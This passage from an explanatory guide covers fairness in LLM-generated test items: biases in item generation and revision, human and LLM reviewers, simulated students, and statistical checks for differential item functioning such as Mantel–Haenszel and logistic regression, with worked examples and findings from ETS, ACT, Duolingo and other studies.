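The developer first writes a specification that states the item's skill, format and difficulty, and anything the item must avoid. The college in the previous section might ask for "a multiple-choice word problem that a learner can solve with one linear equation". The LLM fills in whatever the specification leaves open, such as names, jobs and places. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *Investigating Bias*, cite research showing that models often default to Western names, foods and places even when writing in Arabic. *Developing Standards-Aligned Assessment Content with AI*, a 2026 conference paper on WestEd's work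 with GPT models, reports that light customisation alone did not fix the reading level or cultural relevance of generated passages.

Describing the learner in the specification is risky. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) gave LLMs profiles of Indian and American students and asked for explanations of science and mathematics problems. Every model varied the complexity of its explanations with the student's stated income, and the models also treated students at less prestigious colleges worse. The study did not cover test items, but an item generator that behaved the same way would give poorer applicants algebra questions of a different complexity.

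For a reading or listening test, the LLM next writes a source passage, or the developer supplies one. The topic can favour learners who already know about it, as the baseball study showed. A generated passage can also penalise learners who know the topic if it contains errors. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), 22 educators in Hawai'i discussed AI-generated teaching material, and one described outputs that mixed up parts of different moʻolelo (traditional stories). A child who knows the real story could lose the mark by answering from memory. The educators also objected to material that treated Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past.

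The LLM then drafts the question. Here is an invented draft for the college's algebra test: "Maria cleans houses to make ends meet. Mr Bennett, an attorney, pays her $30 a visit plus $15 an hour, and on Friday he threw in another $15 for good measure. She went home with $105. How many hours did she work for him that day?" The equation is 30 + 15h + 15 = 105, so the answer is 4.

The LLM also writes the wrong options, which test developers call distractors. A good distractor is an answer that a learner would get by making a mistake in the skill being tested. Suppose the LLM offers 5, 6 and 7. A learner who leaves out the extra $15 gets 5, one who leaves out the visit fee gets 6, and one who leaves out both gets 7. But Linh, who knows the algebra, may not know that "threw in" means "added". If she ignores the phrase she gets 5, and if she takes it to mean that Mr Bennett held back $15 she gets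 6. Both answers are among the options, so she has no sign that she has misread the question.

The developer now needs an estimate of the item's difficulty and can ask an LLM for one. But a single estimate gives the difficulty for an unspecified average student, and this item is easy for Jack and much harder for Linh.

Software then filters out items that are duplicates, cover banned topics or look wrong for the level. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, point out that filters which compare new items with an existing bank can reject valid items because they look different. If most items in the bank are about shopping malls and school football, such a filter may discard an item about a fishing village.

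People review the remaining items. At Duolingo, reviewers check generated items for quality and, separately, for fairness and bias. They also look for invented facts, which human item writers rarely produce. According to Burstein and colleagues, the company uses the review results and test takers' comments to improve its prompts, filters and reviewing guidelines. This matters because an LLM will keep repeating the same kind of flaw until somebody changes its instructions.

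### Revising a flawed item

A reviewer can check the demands of the draft about Maria phrase by phrase.

| In the draft | What is wrong with it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "threw in", "for good measure" | The idiom contains a number that the learner needs | A part that costs $15 |
| "to make ends meet" | Another idiom, and the answer does not depend on it | Delete |
| An extra payment on top of the agreed price | Assumes that everyone knows about tipping | The same $15 part |
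| Maria cleans for Mr Bennett, an attorney | Repeats a stereotype about who does which job | A repair worker and a customer |

The revised item reads: "A repair worker charges $30 for a visit plus $15 for each hour. One customer also buys a part for $15. The customer pays $105 in total. How many hours does the worker spend there?" The equation and the options are the same, but a learner who picks 5 has now probably set up the equation incorrectly. The reviewer could have just asked learners to solve 30 + 15h + 15 = 105. That would remove almost all the reading, but the item would no longer test whether learners can turn a situation into an equation, which is part of the construct.

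Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024) give a real example from ETS in *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*. GPT-4 wrote a listening question that asked, "You went to one of The Eras Tour shows, didn't you?" The correct reply was that the speaker loved Taylor Swift. Someone with excellent English who had never heard of the tour could reject that reply as irrelevant. The revised question asks about "the music concert" and the reply praises the performance, so a learner needs only English to connect the two.

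Some developers avoid these problems by giving the software less freedom. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* describes 48 templates that researchers in Luxembourg designed for mathematics items that rely on pictures and use little language. The researchers generated 612 items from the templates and tested them with 35,058 pupils. The items' difficulty depended mainly on the mental steps designed into them, as it should in a fair mathematics item. The approach suits young children learning number skills, but it would not suit a college that wants to assess whether students can solve problems stated in words.

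### What human reviewers catch and miss

Human reviewers are the only screen that can bring in knowledge from outside the data. The Hawai'i educators could see that a story was garbled because they knew the story. But reviewers miss what they take for granted. A panel of people who grew up in Ohio will not notice the phrase "threw in". So a college that tests people like Linh and Denise should have at least one reviewer who learned English as an adult and one who returned to study after a long break.

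Many items still show differential item functioning (DIF) after careful review. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 items from American state tests, all written under standard fairness guidelines. Among items with enough data on English learners, roughly 18 per cent favoured other students of equal measured ability by at least the usual threshold for moderate DIF, and 7 per cent favoured English learners. Some of these results are due to chance, and an item can show DIF without being unfair, but reviewers would probably not have identified most of these items by reading them.

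A developer can estimate how many flawed items a panel misses by having two reviewers work separately. Suppose one finds 30 flawed items, the other finds 24, and 18 items are on both lists, so the pair have found 36 in total. The second reviewer caught 18 of the first one's 30, or 60 per cent. If that reviewer catches 60 per cent of all flawed items, there are about 40 (24 divided by 0.6), and the pair have missed about four. The method assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If they share a background, they will miss the same kinds of flaws, and the true number of missed items will be higher than four.

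The results of screening also depend on the rule for combining reviewers' opinions. For The Learning Agency's *The Universal Math Exam Pilot*, two LLMs wrote over 800 items in the style of the SAT, and at least two teachers scored nearly 300 of them for quality. More than half got the top mark from at least one reviewer. This standard is lenient, because if two reviewers each gave the top mark to a random 30 per cent of items, 51 per cent of items would meet it. In a fairness review, one reviewer's objection should be enough to hold an item back until somebody has dealt with the objection.

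### LLMs as reviewers

Reading thousands of drafts is slow, so developers have tried using LLMs to find the unfair ones. Stowe and colleagues built a test of how well LLMs do this from 601 texts that GPT-4 had written for an English exam. Content experts judged that 118 of the texts, about a fifth, had a fairness problem. Of these, 57 relied on knowledge or experience that some test takers would lack and 74 had content likely to upset people, with 13 counted in both groups. ETS had already rejected all 601 texts for one reason or another, so this rate does not apply to everything GPT-4 wrote.

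They measured the reviewers with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a reviewer catches most flawed texts and raises few false alarms. The best GPT-4 prompt combined a few marked examples with a self-correction step and scored just under 0.8 on familiar types of task. A prompt of over a thousand tokens that summarised all of ETS's fairness guidelines was ineffective. A small model trained on the experts' labels did nearly as well as GPT-4. On the validation data, it raised no false alarms but caught only 15 of the 24 flawed texts.

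The best F1 was only 0.46 on two types of task that the researchers had kept out of development. Part of the drop is because flawed texts were rarer in the new types (15 of 66) than in the familiar test set (half), and false alarms lower F1 more when flaws are rare. A reviewer that catches 80 per cent of flawed texts and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound ones would have an F1 of 0.80 on the familiar set and about 0.65 on the new types. The rest of the drop suggests that the prompts did not work as well on unfamiliar tasks. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but a developer should still test an LLM reviewer again for each new type of item.

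Maeda and Lu (2026) trained a model on human staff's decisions to reject test items. Staff had permanently dropped 34 per cent of the 52,759 state test items in the data, for reasons ranging from poor statistics to cultural bias. The model read each item along with a short critique written by a small LLM. It identified 64 per cent of the rejected items overall, but only 27 per cent of those rejected for bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility.

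This gap increases the share of bias among the bad items that reach human reviewers. If 340 of 1,000 drafts deserve rejection, 40 of them for bias, the model catches about 218 of the 340, including 11 of the 40. Reviewers then receive a pool with 122 bad items, 29 of them biased. The share of bias among the bad items has doubled from 12 to 24 per cent, and reviewers may be less careful because the pool looks clean.

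The model was at a disadvantage because it was not given the reading passages or pictures. Of the items rejected for bias, 91 per cent were English items, where the problem may well lie in the passage. The LLM that wrote the critiques was also very small, with 0.6 billion parameters. The 27 per cent figure is imprecise too, because only 19 per cent of rejected items in the test data had a usable reason on file. A stronger LLM with access to the whole item could narrow the gap, but until someone shows that it does, Maeda and Lu are right that people need to review items for fairness. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) proposes adding automated bias flags to generated items, and also says that the flags require human oversight.

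### Predicting group differences from the wording

Human and LLM reviewers judge whether an item looks unfair, but it is also possible to predict how groups will actually perform. Maeda and Lu (2025) trained a language model to predict the real DIF values of state test items from their text. R², the share of the variation in DIF between items that the predictions account for, ranged from .04 to .32 across eight comparisons, five of which are in the table. The last column divides the squared standard error of the DIF values by their variance, a rough calculation from the study's published averages.

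| Comparison | Students per item in the first group | R² | Variation due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 1,323 | .32 | 27% |
| Hispanic and white students | 1,014 | .16 | 40% |
| Students with and without disabilities | 324 | .11 | 51% |
| English learners and others | 438 | .08 | 17% |
| Native American and white students | 166 | .04 | Nearly all |

So far the method works worst for small groups, though Maeda and Lu suggest that it could help most with them, because there are too few answers to calculate their DIF in the usual way. The result for Native American students is weak evidence about wording either way, because with so few students per item there was hardly any real variation to predict. The result for English learners is more discouraging, because most of the variation in their DIF values was real and the model still failed to predict nearly all of it. One possible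 reason is that the model was not given the reading passages, an omission that affected 37 per cent of items.

The researchers also calculated which words raised or lowered each prediction. Some results look like what a fairness reviewer would hope to find. The names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to go with items that favoured white students, and the phrase "dog walks" appeared in an item that favoured students without disabilities. One item that favoured white over Hispanic students asked for a better word in a long story about a high-school football player.

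Many of the flagged words were school vocabulary, such as "summarize", "text", "equation" and "multiplication", which Maeda and Lu think reflect skills the test is supposed to cover. Girls tend to write better than boys with the same overall score, so writing items favour girls, and "summarize" appears in writing items. Deleting the word would not change the gap, and deleting the writing items would make the test cover less. Other flagged words, such as "a" and "for", look like noise. A flagged word is therefore a reason for a person to reread the item, but not enough reason to remove it.

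State tests are for schoolchildren, so none of the eight comparisons involves age or years away from education. A college therefore could not use this model to find items that are unfair to Denise.

Developers who use all three kinds of screening should let software reject the obvious failures and have people read every remaining item. Passing the software screen should not count as evidence that an item is fair, because the trained model let many biased items through.

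### Simulated students

A tryout with real learners is the surest way to find out how hard an item is, and for whom. But tryouts cost money and take weeks, and people who see the items may leak them. Several groups have asked whether LLMs could replace the learners in these tryouts.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one of the most thorough tests, used 631 multiple-choice mathematics items from the NAEP national assessment, for which the real percentage of correct answers is public. The researchers told open LLMs to answer each item as a pupil at one of four skill levels. A simulated class of 300 had 75 pupils below basic level, 105 at basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. The researchers then compared the percentage of simulated pupils who answered each item correctly with the real percentage.

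They also fitted a standard statistical model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a learner's ability β and an item's difficulty δ:

P(correct) = e^(β − δ) / (1 + e^(β − δ))

If a learner's ability equals an item's difficulty, δ, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73 per cent. Fitting the model to many answers gives an estimate of δ for each item.

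Combining the best LLMs produced correlations with real results of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. Asking an LLM directly what percentage of pupils would get an item right gave correlations near zero. The LLMs that were best at mathematics were often poor at simulating pupils. One model that could solve 93 per cent of the items reached correlations of only 0.51 to 0.62, below several weaker models, probably because it struggled to make a weak pupil's mistakes. Newer and stronger models will not necessarily solve this problem. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that the performance of more than 20 LLMs did not consistently match the ability levels they were told to simulate.

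These correlations are good enough for first sorting drafts into easy and hard, but they reveal almost nothing about fairness because they concern the average pupil. Suppose three items have real success rates of 80, 60 and 40 per cent among most pupils. English learners, who make up a tenth of the class, match the others on two items but get only 30 per cent on the middle one because of an idiom. The overall rate for that item is 57 per cent. A simulation could put the three items in the right order without revealing the 30-point gap.

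The simulated pupils were also bad at predicting which wrong answers real pupils would choose. Their most popular wrong option matched that of real pupils on only 31 to 47 per cent of items, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for guessing. In the draft about Maria, the evidence of unfairness would be that people like Linh choose 5 and 6. A simulation that cannot predict which mistakes pupils make would not show this.

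Giving the simulated pupils first names associated with different genders and ethnic groups increased the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72 for one model, while neutral ID numbers increased it to 0.66. Acquaye and colleagues could not tell whether the names just made the answers more varied or led the model to reproduce stereotypes. They did not specify the simulated pupils' first language, family income or prior knowledge of a topic, so these pupils could not represent the learners most at risk from unfair items.

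*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested whether LLMs can adjust to different populations. Ten models rated the difficulty of 1,031 items from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, from 1 to 10. All ten underestimated the difficulty on average, most by about 1 point and OpenAI's o3 by 3. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between its ratings and real difficulty was between 0.10 and 0.37. Giving every item the average difficulty would have produced smaller errors than any model's ratings did. The researchers had translated the items into English and replaced pictures with descriptions, which made the task harder.

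Brant and colleagues then added a few words to the prompt saying that the students were in Brazil, China, Finland or one of four other countries. The ratings changed by only about 0.35 points between countries, and the direction of the change varied across the four models tested. Only Llama 3 produced an order that matched the countries' reading results in PISA, an international school survey. The data on actual question difficulty came only from Brazilian students, so the study cannot show what the correct shift for Finland would have been. Still, ratings that depend this much on the choice of model are no basis for adapting a test, and the researchers advise developers to keep countries and demographic details out of their prompts.

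Simulated learners are also too much alike. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) reports that the standard deviation of ability was 0.98 among college students but between 0.29 and 0.58 among the respondents simulated by each of six AI models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that if nearly every simulated learner gets the easy items right, their answers cannot distinguish an easy item from a very easy one. A developer could then misjudge the difficulty of the items that weaker learners depend on to show what they know.

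The most direct test of simulated fairness checks comes from outside education. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, presented at a conference in April 2026, four models answered a depression questionnaire as men and women of different backgrounds. Their answers showed DIF by gender, but in a different pattern from human data. *The Average Patient* (2026) describes a related study by Shen and Han in which most items on another depression questionnaire worked differently for AI personas than for real respondents. A likely reason is that a model given one fact about a person falls back on a generic type, an argument that *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites from earlier work.

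Personas might do better on algebra than on questionnaires about mood, which have no right answers. But developers would need evidence of this before relying on personas. A wrong DIF pattern is worse than none, because it would lead a developer to rewrite fair items and release unfair ones that had passed the screening. AIR, an American research organisation, plans to study when AI-generated answers can replace human ones in early checks of this kind.

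For now, a developer needs real learners, and more of them than a small pilot provides. The Learning Agency tested its generated items on 146 students in four countries, or about 36 per country. Maeda and Lu excluded any comparison with fewer than 100 students per group on an item.

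## Testing questions for group differences in real answers

Some unfair items look fine to everyone who reads them, but the developer can also check an item using people's answers once a few hundred have responded. The standard check is for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal measured ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. Analysts compare the focal group, whose treatment they are checking, with a reference group.

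### Comparing people of equal ability

Suppose the college tries out this item: "Use the distributive property to rewrite 4(x + 3) = 28, then solve for x." (Multiplying out gives 4x + 12 = 28, so x is 4.) The reference group is 300 recent school leavers and the focal group is 300 adults who left education ten years ago. Sixty per cent of the leavers get it right, compared with 47 per cent of the adults.

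That 13-point gap may only mean that the adults know less algebra. In *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) call an overall difference like this "impact" and distinguish it from DIF. At a second college, leavers and adults of the same ability might do equally well, with 40 per cent correct in a low ability band, 60 in a middle band and 80 in a high one. If the low, middle and high bands contain 50, 100 and 150 leavers but 150, 100 and 50 adults, then 67 per cent of leavers and 53 per cent of adults get the item right. The gap is again 13 points, although the item has no DIF.

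To tell the two cases apart, an analyst sorts people into bands by total test score and compares the groups within each band. These are the first college's results, with 100 people from each group in every band.

| Band | Leavers right | Leavers wrong | Adults right | Adults wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 2.00 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 1.83 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 1.71 |

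The odds of a correct answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. In the low band they are 40/60 for leavers and 25/75 for adults, so the leavers' odds are twice the adults'. Three bands keep the arithmetic short but are too few for real use, because the leavers in a wide band may still be more able than the adults in it. ACT, which runs an American college admissions test, uses ten bands, according to Lin and Steedle's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*.

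### The Mantel–Haenszel calculation

The usual way to combine the bands comes from medical statistics. Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to test items. In each band, A and B are the numbers of reference-group members who got the item right and wrong, C and D are the same for the focal group, and T is everyone in the band. The combined odds ratio is

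α = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T)

In the example, T is always 200, so it cancels out. The top line is 40 × 75 + 60 × 55 + 80 × 30 = 8,700, and the bottom line is 60 × 25 + 40 × 45 + 20 × 70 = 4,700. The odds ratio is therefore 8,700 / 4,700, or about 1.85. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF.

Analysts then convert the ratio to the delta scale, which ETS uses for item difficulty:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

The logarithm of 1.85 is about 0.616, so delta is about −1.45. A negative value means the item is harder for the focal group than for equally able members of the reference group.

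A significance test shows whether chance could easily have produced such a result. If group made no difference, the leavers would have given about half of the correct answers in each band, 160 in total. They gave 180. The test statistic is

χ² = (|ΣA − ΣE(A)| − ½)² / ΣVar(A)

where E(A) is the expected number and Var(A) its variance. In each band the variance is the sizes of the two groups multiplied together, times the numbers right and wrong, divided by T²(T − 1). The three variances add up to about 33, so χ² is 19.5² / 33, or about 11.5. Chance alone would produce a value that large about 7 times in 10,000.

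NCES's *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* sets out the three classes that the NAEP national assessment uses for test items. An item is in class A if its delta does not differ significantly from zero or is smaller than 1.0 in either direction. It is in class C if its delta is larger than 1.5 in either direction and significantly larger than 1.0. All other items are in class B. If half the adults in a band get an item right, class B starts when about 60 per cent of equally able leavers do, and class C when about 65 per cent do.

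The distributive property item is therefore class B, and analysts would write B− to show that it disadvantages the focal group. But with 300 people in each group, the margin of error on delta is about 0.8 either way, so the true value could be anywhere from −0.6, which is class A, to −2.3, which is well into class C.

If the college had tested only 20 people per group in each band and got the same percentages, the odds ratio would still be 1.85, but χ² would fall to 1.8, which is not significant, so the item would be in class A. A developer who reports that "all items were class A" should therefore say how many people answered them.

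*A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the class C rule often misses DIF even when samples are large. One reason is that if an item's true delta is exactly −1.5, its estimate will go past −1.5 only about half the time, however many people answer it.

### DIF that changes with ability

The Mantel–Haenszel method assumes that an item favours the same group at every level of ability. In an invented item about overtime pay, weaker adults do better than weaker school leavers because they have had payslips, while stronger leavers do better than stronger adults because they practised the quickest method last spring. With 100 people from each group in each ability band, 30, 60 and 85 leavers in the low, middle and high bands answer correctly, compared with 45, 60 and 70 adults. The differences cancel, giving an odds ratio of 1 and a delta of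 0, although the groups differ by 15 percentage points in two of the three bands.

Logistic regression can find this kind of DIF. The analyst fits an equation for the log odds of a correct answer, where P is the chance of getting the item right and "group" is 0 for leavers and 1 for adults:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

If b₂ differs from zero and b₃ does not, the item favours one group by the same amount at every score, which is called uniform DIF. If b₃ differs from zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as scores rise. When scores are coded as the number of bands above or below the middle band, the distributive property item has a b₂ of about −0.6 and a b₃ near zero. The overtime item has a b₂ near zero and a b₃ of about −0.8, which is clearly significant with 300 people per group.

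This matters most for a test with a cut-off. The overtime item helps adults near the college's pass mark if that mark falls in the low band and hurts them if it falls in the high band.

### Age, years away and several traits at once

The convenient groups "recent leavers" and "ten years out" leave out someone who has been away for four years. The analyst can instead put years since education into the regression as a number. For example, if the odds of a correct answer fell by 6 per cent with each year away, someone who has just left education would have 1.2 times the odds of an equally able learner three years out, 1.86 times the odds of one ten years out, and 2.5 times the odds of one fifteen years out, like Denise.

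The decline may not be steady, however, since evidence suggests that most forgetting happens in the first few years. *Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees* (2015) offers a method that finds the cut points from the data, so the analyst does not have to choose age or time bands beforehand. It repeatedly splits people by whichever trait most separates their results on an item. It might show, for example, that an item becomes harder after four years away but does not get any harder after that.

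Testing one trait at a time can also attribute a difference to the wrong trait. Suppose that among people with the same total score, 60 per cent of native English speakers and 40 per cent of native Arabic speakers get an item right, whatever their age. If a quarter of the under-20s and three-quarters of the over-40s are Arabic speakers and the rest are English speakers, 55 per cent of the younger group and 45 per cent of the older group would get it right. An analysis by age alone would find a 10-point difference that comes entirely from language. According to the technical manual for Duolingo's test by Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), Duolingo's analysts test each background variable by itself and again with the others held constant, which guards against this error.

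Traits can also combine, so an item might be harder for older women but not for older men or younger women. *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023) describes a model, moderated nonlinear factor analysis, in which an item's difficulty and how strongly answers to it depend on ability can both vary with several traits and their combinations. The model also lets average ability vary with those traits, so real differences in skill are not counted as DIF. The psychometrician Will Belzak introduced this approach at Duolingo, where analysts look at age effects within each gender and gender effects within each age group. They also check whether screen size affects picture items, since two people with equally good English may not see a photograph equally well.

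No model can separate traits that always go together. If everyone in the data left school at 18, years away from school is just age minus 18. To separate the two, the college would have to recruit some 35-year-olds who finished a course last year and some 22-year-olds who left school at 15. Data on what people do while answering can also help. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) uses such data to reduce DIF, and singles out age as an important variable in computer-based tests. At the college, the data might show that older applicants lose marks on items that need a lot of typing.

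### How many people, and how many false alarms

ACT tries out new items in an unscored booklet at the end of the test and collects about 1,000 answers to each. Lin and Steedle report that ACT requires at least 200 people in each group and 500 in total to test an item for group differences. To reach those numbers, ACT puts all minority students in one group, of whom about 43 per cent are Black, 37 per cent Hispanic and 17 per cent Asian. An item that is unusually hard for Hispanic students and unusually easy for Asian students could easily pass this test.

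Even with samples of this size, tests for DIF miss many items. Lin and Steedle simulated tests in which a tenth of the items were harder for one group by half a standard deviation of ability. With 500 people in the reference group and 100 to 300 in the focal group, the Mantel–Haenszel method detected 56 to 81 per cent of those items, depending on the conditions. Earlier research that they cite concluded that 200 people are enough only for detecting severe DIF.

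A college that tests 150 returning adults a year would have to combine at least two years of answers. Zwick recommends a similar approach for ETS, arguing that better rules for combining data from several test dates and for flagging items would let analysts check more groups. Combining answers is probably the most useful change a small programme can make, since it needs no extra money, only time. The item has to stay unscored in the meantime, or the college will use it to make decisions before knowing whether it is fair.

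DIF tests can also flag sound items by chance. A developer who tests 60 sound items for five pairs of groups runs 300 tests and, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, should expect about 15 false alarms. Requiring a minimum size of difference for classes B and C removes some of these. In Lin and Steedle's simulated English tests without any DIF, the method still put up to 4 per cent of items in class B or C.

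The flagging rates for ACT's real items are not far above that level. Of about 10,200 items, the analysts flagged about 6 per cent for gender and 6 per cent for race or ethnicity. If the method catches 70 per cent of items with real DIF and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the rest, a 6 per cent flagging rate would mean that only about 30 items in every 1,000 have real DIF. The method would flag 21 of those and 39 items without DIF.

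One remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing many items. Under Holm's correction, the analyst ranks the items' p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of items, the next below 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on. In a 96-item test the first limit is about 0.0005, so the distributive property item, at 0.0007, would not be flagged if it had the smallest p-value in the test.

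Holm's correction protects sound items from removal, but it also leaves more unfair items in the test, which harms the learners who meet them. For a fairness check, it seems better to accept the first round of flags and test those items again on new people. In the example above, a second sample would flag about 15 of the 21 items with real DIF but only one or two of the 39 sound ones. Kim, in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning*, adds that the false alarm rate can depend on test length, sample size and the gap between the groups' averages. These factors made little difference in the ACT simulation, but that may not hold for a short test with very unequal groups.

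### When the matching score is biased too

All these methods match people on a score, and that score usually comes from the same test. If the whole test is unfair to a group, matching hides the unfairness. Suppose a 40-item test has a tight time limit that lowers adults' chance of success by 10 percentage points on every item. An adult who would otherwise have got 28 right gets 24, so the analyst compares her with leavers who also got 24. They do equally well on the average item, and no item shows DIF, although the time limit has lowered her score by 4 marks.

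Bias in half of the items produces a more misleading result. If 20 of the 40 items each lower an adult's chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, she loses 2 marks. Leavers with the same total are slightly weaker than she is, by about 5 points on each item. The biased items therefore look only 5 points too hard for adults, and the sound items look 5 points too easy for them. A developer who removed items of both kinds to be even-handed would throw away good items and leave the test as unfair as before.

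Analysts can reduce the problem by refining the matching score. After a first analysis, they remove the flagged items from the total score, match people again and repeat the analysis. In a 2012 review, Zwick concludes that refinement detects more DIF when most of it disadvantages one group but can detect less when the DIF is balanced, and advises refining when analysts don't know which pattern to expect. Contrary to a common assumption, the simulation study *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013) also found that refinement does not always make results more accurate. For adults returning to study, a one-sided pattern is quite likely, so refinement is a sensible default.

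Analysts must also choose whether the total score should include the item under study. In *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, Zwick (1989) explains that including it is correct under the Rasch model, the simple model from the previous section in which success depends only on ability minus difficulty. This result does not hold for items in general. Newer methods, such as the one in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), try to work without a list of items that the analyst already trusts.

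None of these repairs can detect a bias that affects every item equally. For that, the college needs a measure from outside the test. It could ask 100 adults and 100 leavers to solve similar problems on paper with no time limit, and match them on that score instead. The outside measure must also be fair, so it can't be a second test with the same keyboard and time limit. If the total used for matching includes machine-scored essays, any bias in the scorer affects the matching. When a scorer underrates one group's essays, members of that group are matched with less able people, and the other items will look too easy for that group.

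### Results for generated items

The most direct comparison of AI-written and human-written items comes from Poland. Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues did the study for the IEA, which runs the TIMSS survey of school mathematics and science, and reported it in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*. They mixed 96 items written by GPT-4o in Polish with 96 real TIMSS items. They removed duplicates and corrected small errors but otherwise left the generated items unchanged. In autumn 2024, 1,201 fourth-grade pupils each answered a quarter of the items. The researchers tested for DIF between boys and girls with logistic regression and Holm's correction.

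They flagged four items, all in science, with two from each source. The three that favoured boys concerned electrical conductivity, and the one that favoured girls concerned staying healthy.

This is weak evidence that generated items are as fair as human ones. Only about 300 pupils answered each item, and Holm's correction set a strict threshold for significance. By a rough calculation, the test would usually have missed an item where the shares of equally able boys and girls answering correctly differed by 20 percentage points. Interviewers were also told to leave out pupils who were not native speakers, so the study could not test for differences by first language.

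It also found that GPT-4o kept returning to the same topics, such as electrical conductance, which may matter more for fairness. One item that favours boys does little harm, but five versions of it in a generated test would give boys a noticeable advantage. The developer should therefore check how many items share a topic as well as each item's DIF.

The generated items were also worse at separating strong pupils from weak ones. Fifteen of them did this poorly or backwards, compared with six TIMSS items. Lin and Steedle explain how this can distort a DIF analysis. If one group usually scores 10 points higher than another, the gap may shrink to 5 points on an item that hardly measures ability, and the item will seem to favour the lower-scoring group. Developers should discard such items before interpreting DIF results.

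The Luxembourg study of template-based items, described in the previous section, is more detailed and used larger samples. Of its 35,058 pupils, about 22,400 answered some of the generated items. The researchers tested template features for group differences instead of testing items one at a time. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* calls such a difference "differential radical functioning", where a "radical" is a feature that changes an item's difficulty.

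Some features concerned the mathematics itself. In one template, first-graders added dots to mushrooms until they reached a target number. Girls found this easier than boys did when the target was 10, but not when it was 5. That is a difference in the skill being tested, and the researchers do not regard it as unfair.

Other features concerned only the setting, such as which objects appeared in the picture. For these features, results differed most often by migration background, in 8 of 24 templates for numbers and 8 of 24 for shapes. Chance could explain a few of these differences, since the researchers counted every result below the 5 per cent level, but it is unlikely to explain eight in each set. The language that pupils spoke at home mattered much less. Even items without words can therefore depend on culture through their pictures, and the researchers found no common theme that would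 have let them predict which pictures led to group differences.

Testing features is practical for anyone who generates items in bulk, because every item from a template adds data on its features, and one correction to the template fixes all the items it will produce. But these templates came from teachers and psychologists, and an LLM that writes each item from scratch gives the analyst no such list of features.

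Ouazzani (2026), in *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, studied the first part of the Certified Internal Auditor exam, which adults take worldwide. The study found that items written with AI assistance were easier on average than traditional ones but about as good at separating strong from weak candidates. The difference in difficulty remained after allowing for candidates' region, but this comparison does not show whether any individual item favoured a region.

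The AI-assisted items also had fewer wrong options that anybody chose. If two of the three wrong options are obviously wrong, someone who does not know the answer has a 50 per cent chance of guessing it instead of 25 per cent. People with recent practice in multiple-choice tests are probably better at spotting such options, so these items could favour Jack over Denise.

On the Duolingo English Test, AI-written and human-written items have shown similar amounts of DIF overall, but different amounts for certain groups. People had reviewed both kinds for fairness before use, so reviewers missed some problems in both. A single overall figure can also miss these group differences, because switching from human-written to AI-written items can leave the total the same while moving the disadvantage from one group to another.

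These results give no reason to think generated items have more DIF than human-written ones. They do not show that generated items are safe for people like Denise, because none of the studies looked at time away from education.

### How Duolingo checks its items

Slides from Duolingo (2024) show that the company reviews generated items for quality and fairness, then pilots them before they go live. Analysts test for DIF only afterwards, in a yearly evaluation, and a second fairness review follows. The company has plenty of data for this, with 467,174 certified tests in the year to June 2025. However, people who take the test before the analysis get scores that depend partly on items that may later fail it. ACT avoids this by testing for DIF while items are still unscored, though its unscored booklet takes extra time for every student.

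Duolingo's public accounts differ on what happens to items that show DIF. On its blog, the company says it retires any such item from the test so that experts can examine it. The technical manual by Naismith and colleagues describes a more lenient rule. Staff keep an item with significant DIF if they judge it fair and relevant to the construct, and they keep items with minor DIF that does not unduly affect scores. They revise or retire an item only if the DIF is large and nobody can justify it. The manual's rule is reasonable, but its effect depends on how often staff decide that an item is justified, and a university that relies on the test could fairly ask how often they do.

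### What to do with a flagged item

A DIF flag shows that learners from two groups performed differently on one item despite having the same total score. If the difference isn't due to chance, the item may demand something outside the construct, such as knowing the phrase "distributive property", or it may test a part of the construct on which the groups really differ. For example, adults who left school ten years ago may have kept their arithmetic but forgotten the rule for dividing an inequality by a negative number. An item on that rule will show DIF against them, but the item is fair if the college course depends on the rule.

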